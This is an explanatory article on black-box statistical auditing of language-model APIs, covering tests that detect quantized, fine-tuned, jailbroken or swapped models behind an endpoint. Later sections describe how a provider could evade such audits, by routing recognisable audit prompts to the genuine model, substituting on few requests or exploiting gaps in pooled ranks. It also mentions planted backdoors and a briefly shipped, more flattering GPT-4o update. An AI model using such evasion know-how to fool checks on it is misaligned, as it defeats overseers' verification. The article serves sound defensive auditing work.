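# Black-box verification of language models: detecting quantization, fine-tuning, hidden jailbreak prompts and model replacement

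## What the auditor checks and what an API lets them see

Black-box verification of a language model means checking from the outside whether a company that sells access to the model is really running it. Most people who use large language models send prompts to a provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider's computers run the model and return text. Often they have no alternative. Most users of Llama 3.1 405B have to go through a third party because the model is too large for their own machines, even though Meta lets anyone download it (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, *Model Equality Testing*, 2024).

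The customer picks a model by name and pays the price listed for it. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set in training and determine how it behaves, stay on the provider's machines, along with the software around them. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists system prompts, misuse filters, inference settings, hardware and serving code among the parts that a provider can change while keeping the same public name. The auditor, who may be a customer, a researcher or a regulator, wants to know whether the claimed model (the one the provider names) is the one that answers at a given endpoint, meaning one model as offered by one provider at one network address.

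### How a model turns a prompt into text

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 has 128,256 of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or the provider sets. The serving software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows what the temperature does.

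| Token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Log probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.87 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 0.12 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.02 |

Lowering the temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token. At temperature zero the software always picks that token, which is called greedy decoding. The log probabilities, or logprobs, in the fourth column are the logarithms of the probabilities, and some APIs return them with the text.

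Because responses are drawn at random, the same prompt sent twice usually returns two different texts, even when both come from the genuine model. A single response therefore can't identify a model. The output distribution, which is the probability of each possible response to each possible prompt, does identify it, but an auditor with an API key sees only samples from that distribution.

### Four kinds of substitution

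In this field, "substitution" means serving anything whose output distribution differs from that of the claimed model. A provider can do this in four main ways, and may apply any of them to only some requests.

Quantization stores each of a model's weights in fewer bits, usually 8 or 4 where the released version typically uses 16. The quantized copy is still recognisably the same model, but its output probabilities differ slightly. Providers quantize to save money, since a smaller copy needs less GPU memory and often runs faster. This isn't deceptive if the provider discloses it. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 endpoints for two open models and found eight that openly offer 4-bit weights. A customer of one of those eight has bought a 4-bit copy, so the fair comparison is with another 4-bit copy.

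Fine-tuning trains a model further on new examples, which changes its weights but not its size or architecture. The examples may be innocuous, or they may teach the model to answer harmful requests. A provider may fine-tune a model to add a feature. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that is short of capacity and sends overflow traffic to a less busy fine-tuned variant. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) adds the possibility of sabotage, where an insider or a compromised supplier plants a backdoor in the weights and the provider is itself a victim.

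A hidden system prompt changes the text that the provider places before the user's prompt, but not the model's weights. The model processes both texts as one input, so a few added sentences can alter every answer. They can even override the model's safety training if they amount to a jailbreak, which is wording that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Chauvin and colleagues recall that on three occasions in 2025, users of X encountered a version of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with a modified system prompt. The company blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third.

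In model replacement, another model answers under the claimed model's name. It may be a smaller model from the same family or a model from a different developer. A provider can save a lot of money by billing for Llama 3.1 405B and running the 70B version. Replacement can also result from a bug. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug report on LM Studio, a program for running models locally, whose server ignored the model name in a request whenever only one model was running.

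Resale makes replacement easier because it puts a middleman between the customer and the machine running the model. A gateway, which offers many vendors' models through one address, can return output from the wrong model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) lists misconfiguration, cost control and misrepresentation as possible causes. The problem is common among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), 11 of 24 reseller endpoints failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers to chosen questions.

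The test can only detect that the text comes from a different distribution. It can't tell whether the wrong model is behind the endpoint because of fraud or a bug, though the motive matters a good deal for what the customer should do next.

### The check as a hypothesis test

Auditors need statistical tests because the same model can return different text for the same prompt, even at temperature zero. Cai and colleagues compared API outputs with those of trusted local copies of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on 100 prompts at this setting, and the API outputs never exactly matched the local ones. Arithmetic on graphics cards is not perfectly repeatable, providers implement the same model differently, and, as Chauvin and colleagues explain, other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly change the logits. If one early token changes, the rest of the text can change too.

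So the auditor compares distributions. Zhu and colleagues write the question as a null hypothesis, the default assumption that the evidence has to overturn:

$$H_0:\quad E_s(y \mid x) = R_s(y \mid x)\quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y$$

The left side is the probability that the endpoint answers prompt $x$ with response $y$. The right side is the same probability for the reference model, a copy of the claimed model that the auditor runs and trusts. The subscript $s$ stands for the decoding parameters, such as the temperature, which must be the same on both sides. The alternative hypothesis, which covers all four kinds of substitution, is that the two distributions differ on at least one prompt.

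The terms for judging such a test are easier to learn with a coin. Suppose a referee says a coin is fair, and a player gets to toss it 20 times to check. The null hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The player decides beforehand to reject it if the coin lands heads 15 or more times, or 5 or fewer. A fair coin does this about 4% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate, the chance of accusing an honest referee. The player chose the rule to keep this rate at or below 5%, and that limit is the significance level, written α. If the coin actually lands heads 70% of the time, the player will correctly reject the null hypothesis in about 42% of attempts, which is the test's power against this particular coin.

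The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would give a result at least as lopsided as the one the player actually saw. For 16 heads it is about 1.2%, which is below α, so the player rejects the null. Because the p-value is computed on the assumption that the coin is fair, it cannot measure how likely the coin is to be fair, though people often misread it that way.

In an audit, the honest endpoint corresponds to the fair coin, and each toss is an API response that costs money. Gao and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both set α at 0.05, so a correctly calibrated test flags at most about one honest endpoint in twenty.

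A result of "not flagged" never shows that the endpoint and the reference model are identical. A coin that lands heads 55% of the time is biased, but it passes the 20-toss rule about 94% of the time. With 1,000 tosses and a rule that flags fair coins equally often, the player would catch it about 88% of the time. Language models add another difficulty because the null hypothesis covers every possible prompt, while the auditor tries only a few (25 at a time in the main simulations of Gao and colleagues, 100 in each trial of Zhu and colleagues). A hidden instruction that affects only questions about one company may leave no trace in a hundred prompts about cooking and homework. "Not flagged" therefore means only that this test found no difference on these prompts with this many samples. How reassuring that is depends on the test's power to detect the change the auditor is worried about.

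### What comes back from an API

Every API returns text. Beyond that, access varies by provider, by model and by month.

APIs usually give the auditor some control over decoding, but an endpoint may ignore the requested settings. *API-TAIL* includes a short probe of whether endpoints respond to the temperature setting, and six of the 36 endpoints with a complete probe appeared to ignore it. The null hypothesis assumes the same settings on both sides, so if an endpoint runs at its own temperature, an unmodified copy of the right model can look like a different one.

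Logprobs carry far more information than text. A sampled token is one draw from the distribution, while logprobs give the probabilities of the leading candidates. With logprobs, Chauvin and colleagues could monitor endpoints using a one-letter prompt, "x", and a single token of output. But most endpoints don't offer them. In December 2025, the same researchers sent a request to all 813 endpoints listed on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 that gave a valid answer, 164 (23%) returned logprobs. Each of the 164 returned between 5 and 20 candidate tokens out of a vocabulary that may exceed 100,000.

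Lists of which providers return logprobs go out of date quickly. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues compiled one covering eleven providers. DeepSeek and OpenAI then returned logprobs for the top 20 tokens, and Hugging Face, Anyscale and Google's Vertex AI for the top five. Anthropic, Mistral, Amazon Bedrock and Nebius returned none, but later that year Chauvin and colleagues collected logprobs from 36 Nebius endpoints.

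Access to logprobs has mostly shrunk for the leading closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that OpenAI returned logprobs for 20 candidate tokens with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, none with GPT-5, and at most five with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and only in some configurations. Google returned 20 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and none from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. Anthropic has never returned logprobs for Claude. A survey in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) found a documented range of 0 to 20 for OpenAI's interface, well above the five that Hsiao reports for the newer models, so an auditor has to send a request to find out what a model returns rather than rely on the documentation.

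Providers can also withdraw API features that auditors use. Cai and colleagues note that several large providers removed or restricted logit bias, a setting that lets a user make chosen tokens more or less likely, after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of logits.

A few APIs attach metadata to their responses, but an auditor can't rely on it to identify the model. OpenAI returns a field named system_fingerprint, meant to indicate the configuration behind a response. Ristea and Mavroudis collected 69,600 observations of this field across six model names over two months and found no endpoint where it was stable enough to identify a system, even among versions pinned to a date. A provider who lies about the model can also lie in the metadata, so a test that has to work on any endpoint, including a dishonest one, must use the text of the responses.

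### Why the auditor needs a reference model

An auditor can learn little from an endpoint's text without something to compare it with, which the reference model provides. The auditor can generate as many genuine responses from it as they want without paying API charges. They can also score the endpoint's responses, because having the weights lets them compute the probability the claimed model would assign to each token in any text, including text it didn't write.

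Both jobs require open weights, meaning that the developer has published them for download, as Meta does for Llama, Google for Gemma and Alibaba for Qwen. Zhu and colleagues list this requirement as a limitation of their method. Size can be a problem even when the weights are open. The models they used had at most 11 billion parameters (individual weights) and ran on a single graphics card, but a customer who rents Llama 3.1 405B because it is too large for their own hardware cannot easily host a reference copy. Cai and colleagues allow the auditor to use a trusted provider instead of a local copy, but the check then depends on that provider being honest.

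With closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, the auditor doesn't have the weights and can only compare API outputs with each other. Gao and colleagues note that the reference sample can come from the same API at an earlier date, and Chauvin and colleagues used this approach to track 189 endpoints, open and closed, hourly for more than four months. Comparing an endpoint with its own past can show that something changed, but not that the model was wrong from the first day.

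The other option is to compare the endpoint with a different seller's. *KBF* (2026) takes the developer's official API as the reference and tests whether a suspect reseller's endpoint behaves the same way. This is a sensible way to catch a dishonest reseller, but it assumes that the developer is honest and that the official endpoint does not change during the audit. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o markedly more flattering, then withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name GPT-4o stayed the same throughout. If the official endpoint changes like that after the auditor samples it but before they sample the reseller, an honest reseller will appear dishonest.

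## Two tests that compare an API's text with a trusted copy of the model

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can send the same prompts to the copy and the API, then compare the responses. There are too many possible responses to estimate the probability of each one from a few hundred samples. With 25 prompts and completions of up to 50 tokens, Gao and colleagues count about $5 \times 10^{256}$ combinations of prompt and completion for Llama 3. A practical test therefore reduces each response to something simpler, and the choice of reduction determines which changes the test can detect.

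The crudest way to compare two models is to mark each response right or wrong and compare their accuracy. But models with the same accuracy can write very different responses. In Gao and colleagues' data, one provider's version of Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-bit copy both solved fewer than 10% of the coding problems, but the provider's version wrote incorrect code while the 4-bit copy wrote nonsense.

The Hamming MMD test counts how often two responses have the same token in the same position. The rank-based uniformity test (RUT) measures how predictable each API response is to the reference model, and checks whether the reference model's own responses are equally predictable.

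### The Hamming MMD test

MMD, or maximum mean discrepancy, is a distance between two distributions that Gretton and colleagues turned into a general statistical test in 2012. If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its responses should resemble the reference model's responses about as closely as those resemble one another. If it runs something else, two responses from the same source will on average be more alike than two from different sources.

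To measure resemblance the auditor needs a kernel, which is a function that takes two texts and returns a similarity. The Hamming kernel lines up two completions and counts the positions where they match:

$$k(y, y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\}$$

Here $y_i$ is the token at position $i$, $L$ is the maximum length, and the term after the sum is 1 when the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The auditor pads shorter completions with a special token so that all of them have length $L$. With $N$ reference responses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and $N$ API responses $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to one prompt, the estimated distance is

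$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\Big[\sum_{j \neq l} k(r_j, r_l) + \sum_{j \neq l} k(a_j, a_l)\Big] - \frac{2}{N^2}\sum_{j,\,l} k(r_j, a_l)$$

This is the average similarity within the reference set, plus the average similarity within the API set, minus twice the average similarity between the sets. For example, suppose the reference model answers a prompt with "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the API answers with "a dog sat" and "the dog ran".

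| Pair | Sources | Matching positions |
|---|---|---|
| the cat sat / the cat ran | both reference | 2 |
| a dog sat / the dog ran | both API | 1 |
| the cat sat / a dog sat | one of each | 1 |
| the cat sat / the dog ran | one of each | 1 |
| the cat ran / a dog sat | one of each | 0 |
| the cat ran / the dog ran | one of each | 2 |

The within-set averages are 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The between-set average is 1, and doubling it gives 2. The estimate is 3 − 2 = 1.

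The condition $j \neq l$ excludes comparisons of a response with itself. Every text matches itself in all positions, so including these self-pairs (and dividing by $N^2$) would raise the estimate here from 1 to 2.5. It would also make the average estimate positive for an endpoint that runs the right model. Without self-pairs, that average is zero, though individual estimates can be negative.

To interpret a distance of 1, the auditor needs to know what distances an honest endpoint produces. One way to estimate them is to shuffle the labels "reference" and "API". If both sets of responses come from the same model, the labels are arbitrary, and any other division into two sets of the same sizes is as likely as the real one. The auditor recomputes the distance for many random divisions, and the p-value is the share of them that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

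The four toy responses can form two pairs in three ways. The real division gives 1. Putting "the cat sat" with "a dog sat" and "the cat ran" with "the dog ran" also gives 1, and the remaining division gives −2. Two of the three values are at least as large as the real one, so the p-value is 2/3 and the auditor has no evidence of substitution. With samples this small, the p-value can't fall below 1/3. Ten responses on each side give 92,378 divisions for a single prompt, so the p-value can be much smaller.

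Zhu and colleagues ran this test with 500 random shuffles. In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues instead drew both sets from the reference model 1,000 times and recorded the distances. This directly shows what distances to expect from an honest API, but it takes many more reference samples. When they repeated the experiments on two models using shuffling, the test had similar power.

With several prompts, the kernel returns zero for any two responses to different prompts, so the test compares only responses to the same prompt and averages the distances over prompts. Each prompt's true distance is zero or more, so a difference on one prompt can't cancel a difference on another. Gao and colleagues varied the number of prompts from 1 to 100 and found that power rises with more prompts if the auditor takes ten samples of each.

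### Why exact matches fail on small samples

A stricter alternative to counting matching positions is a kernel that returns 1 if two completions are identical and 0 otherwise. In theory it is the better choice, because with enough samples it can reveal any difference between two distributions. With few samples, however, it finds almost no identical pairs. No two of the four toy responses are identical, so every term in the formula is zero, and shuffling the labels doesn't change the result.

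Real completions of 50 tokens have the same problem. Gao and colleagues asked models to continue paragraphs from Wikipedia and took ten samples per prompt. The exact-match test had a power of 0.05 against a 4-bit copy, while the Hamming test had a power of 0.93. The gap was much smaller on coding problems (0.77 against 1.00), presumably because there are fewer natural ways to finish a short program, so more completions are duplicates.

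A kernel based on edit distance allows for inserted and deleted tokens, so it should in principle work better on text that has shifted by one position. It also did poorly, with a power of 0.15 against a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B. The kernel takes the exponential of minus the distance, so two completions ten edits apart get a similarity of about 0.00005. In practice only near-duplicates count, which may explain the low power. The researchers also tried a kernel that counts all shared substrings. It can detect any difference in principle, but it was so slow that they cut their simulations from 100 trials to 20.

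The Hamming kernel gets its power on small samples by discarding information. Its expected distance for one prompt is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{v}\big(P_i(v) - Q_i(v)\big)^2$$

where $P_i(v)$ and $Q_i(v)$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the endpoint put token $v$ at position $i$. The formula contains how often each token appears at each position and nothing about which tokens appear together. Imagine a reference model that answers a pair of questions with "yes yes" half the time and "no no" the other half, and a substitute that answers "yes no" or "no yes". Both models say "yes" half the time at each position, so the expected distance is zero, although they never give the same answer. No amount of sampling would help. Gao and colleagues prove the general point in an appendix and argue that quantization, watermarking and fine-tuning usually do change the frequencies at individual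 positions.

The test is even weaker on a live API. Endpoints usually return text rather than tokens, and different models split text into tokens differently, so the auditor has to compare outputs character by character. For the 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, comparing characters instead of tokens cut the test's power from 0.93 to 0.38 at ten samples per prompt. With fifty samples per prompt, power rose to 1.00.

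### The rank-based uniformity test

The Hamming MMD test uses the reference model only to generate text. RUT also uses it to score the API's responses, and there is some evidence that this kind of scoring helps when samples are scarce. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, with fewer than about 1,000 samples, the best tests that used the model's probabilities had more power than tests that only compared samples. With more samples the order reversed, which the researchers attributed to the approximations that the probability-based tests need.

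Zhu and colleagues designed RUT for that low-sample setting and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. In their experiments, an audit works as follows.

1. The auditor picks 100 prompts of the kind that ordinary users send, and sends each one to the endpoint once.
2. The reference model answers each prompt 100 times with the same decoding settings (a temperature of 0.5 and at most 30 tokens).
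3. The auditor gives each of the 101 responses to a prompt a score, the log-rank, which measures how predictable the response is to the reference model.
4. The auditor finds where the API response's score falls among the 100 reference scores and writes this as a fraction between 0 and 1.
5. The auditor tests whether the 100 fractions, one per prompt, are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the endpoint runs the claimed model, its response comes from the same distribution as the other hundred, so it is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. Over many prompts, the fractions should be uniformly distributed. A different model will tend to write text that is more or less surprising under the reference model than the reference model's own text, and the fractions will cluster at one end.

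The auditor computes the log-rank by running the response through the reference model. At each position, the model ranks its vocabulary from most to least likely given the text so far, and the auditor records the rank of the token that comes next in the response. The log-rank is the average of the natural logarithms of these ranks. If a four-token response consists of the model's first, first, third and second choices, the logarithms are 0, 0, 1.10 and 0.69, and the log-rank is 0.45. A response made up entirely of first choices scores 0.

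With $s_i$ as the score of the API response to prompt $i$ and $s_{i1}, \dots, s_{im}$ as the scores of the $m$ reference responses, the rank is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\Big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\Big)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 30 of 100 reference responses score lower than the API response and 10 score the same, the rank falls at random between 0.30 and 0.40. Ties are common because short responses at a low temperature often repeat, and every response made up of first choices scores exactly 0. Without the random number, ranks would pile up at a few values and the test would flag honest endpoints.

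Some prompts therefore contribute very little. If the reference model gives the same answer all 100 times and the API gives that answer too, the rank is random. The prompt is informative only if the API's response gets a different score, which makes the rank 0 or 1.

### From ranks to a verdict

RUT measures evenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic, which compares the ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, with the positions that $n$ perfectly spaced ranks would occupy:

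$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_{(i)} - u_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}, \qquad u_i = \frac{i - 1/2}{n}$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest rank and $u_i$ is the $i$-th evenly spaced position. Suppose an auditor tries five prompts and gets ranks of 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.60.

| Sorted rank | Evenly spaced position | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.0324 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.0900 |
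| 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.1225 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.0900 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.337, and adding 1/60 gives a statistic of 0.354. The critical value at the 5% level is about 0.46 and changes little with the number of ranks. marap (2015), a poster on an engineering forum, quotes a published table that gives 0.458 for 20 ranks. So the auditor doesn't reject, even though all but one of the ranks lie below 0.5. If ten prompts gave the same pattern, with each of the five ranks appearing twice, the statistic would be 0.708 and the auditor would reject.

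Low ranks mean that the API's responses are more predictable than the reference model's. An endpoint that runs at a lower temperature than the auditor requested would produce this pattern, and so would a substitute model that favors obvious wording. The p-value doesn't distinguish between these two causes, but a histogram of the ranks at least shows the direction of the difference.

The p-value is reliable at this sample size, provided the ranks of an honest endpoint are uniform. Csörgő and Faraway's *The Exact and Asymptotic Distributions of Cramér-Von Mises Statistics* shows that a simple correction to the large-sample formula is practically exact with as few as seven observations. Getting enough power is harder. Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed for a given power is inversely proportional to the squared distance between the actual distribution of ranks and the uniform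 one. A change that shifts the distribution half as far from uniform therefore takes about four times as many prompts to detect.

The rank formula has a small flaw. When there are no ties, an honest endpoint's rank can only be 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, with equal probability for each of the 101 values, and that isn't quite a uniform distribution. *API-TAIL*, which uses an adapted RUT as a baseline, replaces the formula with

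$$r_i = \frac{a + U_i\,(b+1)}{m+1}$$

where $a$ is the number of reference scores below the API response's score and $b$ is the number equal to it. This treats the API response as one of $m + 1$ responses in a single line-up, and the random number spreads each possible place over an interval of width $1/(m+1)$. The result is exactly uniform for an honest endpoint.

The correction makes little difference with 100 reference responses per prompt. For an honest endpoint, 100 prompts and no ties, the statistic averages 0.170 under the original formula and 0.167 under the corrected one. But if an auditor generated only ten reference responses per prompt to save computing time, the average under the original formula would double to 0.333, and the test would flag honest endpoints far more than 5% of the time.

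### How the researchers chose log-rank

RUT would work with any score that turns a response into a number. Zhu and colleagues compared five candidates:

- log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to the whole response
- token rank, the average place of each token in the reference model's ordering
- log-rank
- entropy, which measures how uncertain the reference model is about the next token as it reads the response
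- the ratio of log-likelihood to log-rank, which Su and colleagues had proposed in 2023 for detecting machine-written text

They ran 500 trials for each pair of models, each with ten random prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and ChatGPT. For each prompt, they generated 50 completions from the reference model and 50 from the altered one. They then computed each score's ROC AUC, which is the probability that a random completion from one model scores higher than one from the other, and averaged it over the ten prompts. A score that doesn't distinguish the models gets about 0.5. Log-rank gave the averages furthest from 0.5 across the comparisons, which covered quantized copies, hidden jailbreak prompts and models served on other hardware or by outside providers.

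The researchers don't explain why log-rank performed best, but it probably beats plain token rank because a single unlikely token distorts it less. If a 30-token response has 29 tokens ranked first and one ranked 5,000th, its average rank is 168, nearly all of it from that one token. The natural logarithm of 5,000 is only 8.5, so the average log-rank is 0.28, and changes in the other tokens' ranks still affect it noticeably.

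The evidence for log-rank is a little weaker than 500 trials might suggest, because the trials used the same three base models and the same source of prompts as the main tests of RUT. This gave log-rank an advantage in those tests, although later tests on mathematics and coding prompts provide some check. The averaging also affects which score is chosen. If a score separates two models well but in opposite directions on different prompts, ROC AUCs of 0.7 and 0.3 average to 0.5 and the score looks useless. The procedure therefore favours scores that move in the same direction on most prompts, which is what RUT needs.

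### What uniform ranks leave open

Zhu and colleagues argue that uniform ranks imply equal models. If the ranks for a given prompt are uniform, the API's scores have the same distribution as the reference model's scores. If every possible response also has its own score, the responses must have the same distribution too. The argument is valid, but log-rank can give different responses the same score. Zhu and colleagues accept that a unique score for every response is generally infeasible, and they ask instead for a score whose distribution changes whenever the model's does. Log-rank doesn't guarantee that either, and a model with four possible responses provides a counterexample.

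| Response | Places of its two tokens | Log-rank | Reference model | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a cat | 1, 1 | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| a dog | 1, 2 | 0.35 | 30% | 0% |
| the cat | 2, 1 | 0.35 | 20% | 50% |
| the dog | 2, 2 | 0.69 | 10% | 10% |

The substitute never produces "a dog" and produces "the cat" far more often, but half of its responses still score 0.35, so the ranks stay uniform and RUT can't detect the change. The Hamming MMD test can, because "a" drops from 70% to 40% in the first position and "cat" rises from 60% to 90% in the second. In the yes-and-no example, the Hamming test misses the change but RUT detects it, because the reference model never produces "no" after "yes", so the substitute's answers contain unlikely tokens and get high log-ranks. A perfect coincidence of this kind is improbable in real responses of 30 tokens, but a partial one reduces a test's power, so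 an auditor who has the budget for both tests can detect more changes than with either alone.

Pooling creates a second gap. RUT gets one rank from each prompt, and a single rank is no evidence of anything, so the test has to throw the ranks from all prompts together. Suppose a substitute is more predictable than the claimed model on half the prompts, where its ranks have density $2 - 2r$, and less predictable on the other half, where they have density $2r$. On prompts of the first sort the average rank is 1/3, and on the rest it is 2/3. The pooled density is

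$$\tfrac{1}{2}(2 - 2r) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2r) = 1$$

which is perfectly uniform. The substitute differs from the claimed model on every single prompt, yet RUT flags it no more often than it flags an honest endpoint, and adding prompts doesn't help. A fine-tuned copy that has become terser on coding questions and more rambling in conversation could come close to this pattern.

Weather forecasters have long known about this problem because they use the same kind of ranks to check whether the observed weather falls evenly among the outcomes in a set of simulated forecasts. *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* warns that unreliable forecasts can still produce a flat histogram. The usual remedy is to sort the cases into groups and check each group separately. An auditor can do the same by deciding in advance to test, for example, coding prompts and conversational prompts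 separately, with a stricter significance level because there are two tests. Each group then has fewer ranks, so the tests have less power to detect changes that affect all prompts in the same way.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov baseline

To find out how much the ranking adds, Zhu and colleagues built a simpler test from the same data. It puts the log-rank scores of the 100 API responses in one set and those of the 10,000 reference responses in another, ignoring which prompt each score came from. It then compares the sets with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test. For every possible score, the KS test calculates the fraction of each set at or below that score. Its statistic is the largest difference between the two fractions.

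This baseline almost never raises a false alarm. In comparisons of the same model on two types of graphics card, the KS test flagged a difference in 0.2% of trials for Llama, 0.4% for Mistral and none for Gemma. These rates are far below the 5% that the significance level allows, so the test is conservative. Its threshold is too high, and it will miss substitutions that a lower threshold would catch.

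This happens because the standard KS threshold assumes that each set is a random sample from one distribution, but the API set contains exactly one response to each prompt. Some prompts have predictable answers and low scores, others have open-ended answers and high scores, and both sets contain the same mixture by design. If each prompt had a fixed score, the two sets would match perfectly and the largest difference would always be zero. Real scores do vary, but the shared mixture of prompts still makes the sets more alike than random samples would be. RUT avoids this by ranking each response only against other responses to the same prompt.

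RUT therefore outperformed the KS test in the study both because ranking within prompts uses the data better and because the KS threshold is badly set. On the same pairs of graphics cards, RUT flagged 5.8% to 9.4% of trials and the Hamming MMD test flagged 8.4% to 14.2%, so in practice both applied a looser standard than the KS test. Some of these flags may reflect real numerical differences between the cards. An auditor could set a fairer threshold for the KS test by generating one extra reference response per prompt, treating these as if they came from the API, and repeating this many times to find the threshold that the reference responses exceed 5% of the time.

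### What each test costs

The three tests used the same number of API calls in the study by Zhu and colleagues, but they divided them up differently.

| | RUT | KS baseline | Hamming MMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| API responses per prompt | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| API calls in total | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reference responses in total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

RUT needs a hundred times as many local generations as the Hamming MMD test. At 30 tokens each, RUT's generations total at most 300,000 tokens, which takes modest compute for the small models in the study but could take a lot for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters. When Gao and colleagues raised the number of local generations for the Hamming test from 10 to 400 per prompt and kept the API sample fixed, the test's power improved only slightly.

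The number of prompts probably matters more. The Hamming MMD test needs repeated responses to each prompt because it compares API responses with one another, so 100 calls cover only ten prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 250 calls in their main experiments, with longer completions and a temperature of 1. The comparison with RUT is fair in terms of API cost, but it doesn't show the Hamming test at its best. An auditor can also divide the calls differently. *API-TAIL* ran an adapted version with two API responses per prompt, which covers 100 prompts with 200 calls.

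Repeated prompts have another drawback if the provider is trying to avoid detection. Ten identical requests in a row look unlike normal traffic, and Zhu and colleagues point out that a provider could recognise them and send them to the genuine model. RUT's requests are harder to recognise because it sends each prompt once and takes its prompts from real conversations. The researchers didn't test RUT against a provider who knows how it works, but they suggest that such a provider might predict which prompts would produce unusual log-ranks and route only those to the genuine model.

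## Partial substitution and how detection power is measured

A provider can substitute on some requests and not on others. If they send one request in ten to a cheaper copy, they keep only a tenth of the possible saving, but nine responses in ten are genuine. Zhu and colleagues write the output distribution of such an endpoint as a mixture:

$$E_s(y \mid x) = \big(1 - q(x)\big)\,R_s(y \mid x) + q(x)\,A_s(y \mid x)$$

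Here $E_s$ and $R_s$ are the distributions of the endpoint and the reference model, as before, and $A_s$ is the substitute's. The routing probability $q(x)$ is the chance that the provider sends prompt $x$ to the substitute. Its average over all requests is the substitution rate, $q$.

The routing probability can vary for reasons the auditor never sees. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, list the prompt, the customer's service tier, the system load and how much a request resembles an audit. An auditor may therefore encounter a different substitution rate than paying customers do. Most simulations assume that every request has the same chance $q$ of going to the substitute, which makes the arithmetic simplest.

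### Why 10% substitution takes a hundred times the requests

Suppose an auditor runs RUT on an endpoint with a constant rate $q$. A response from the claimed model has a uniform rank, so the probability that its rank is at most $r$ is simply $r$. For a response from the substitute, call this probability $F(r)$. The endpoint's ranks then follow

$$F_q(r) = (1-q)\,r + q\,F(r), \qquad\text{so}\qquad F_q(r) - r = q\,\big(F(r) - r\big)$$

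At 10% substitution, the deviation from uniform is a tenth of what it would be at 100%. The Cramér–von Mises distance squares the deviation before adding it up, so it shrinks by a factor of a hundred:

$$\int_0^1 \big(F_q(r) - r\big)^2 dr = q^2 \int_0^1 \big(F(r) - r\big)^2 dr$$

The number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to this distance, so the number of requests grows as $1/q^2$. Zhu and colleagues prove the inverse proportionality but don't extend it to partial substitution. Compared with total substitution, a rate of 50% takes 4 times as many requests, 25% takes 16 times, 10% takes 100 times and 5% takes 400 times.

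The same thing happens with coins. If someone swaps a fair coin for one that lands heads 70% of the time, a player needs roughly 50 tosses for an 80% chance of detecting the swap. If the biased coin is used for only a tenth of the tosses, heads turn up 52% of the time and the player needs about 4,900. The surplus of heads grows in proportion to the number of tosses, while random variation grows with its square root. A surplus per toss one-tenth the size therefore takes a hundred times as many tosses to detect.

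The rule favours the provider. By halving the substitution rate they give up half of the saving, but the auditor's bill quadruples.

This scaling is only reliable for small differences, because the lemma behind it describes the limit as the distance goes to zero. Suppose 100 requests are just enough to detect a substitute that answers 11% of them. Scaling up to total substitution gives 1.2 requests, which is unreliable because the lemma is a large-sample approximation and doesn't hold for audits that small. Scaling down is safer. A substitution rate of 5.5% would take about 400 requests to detect, and 1.1% about 10,000.

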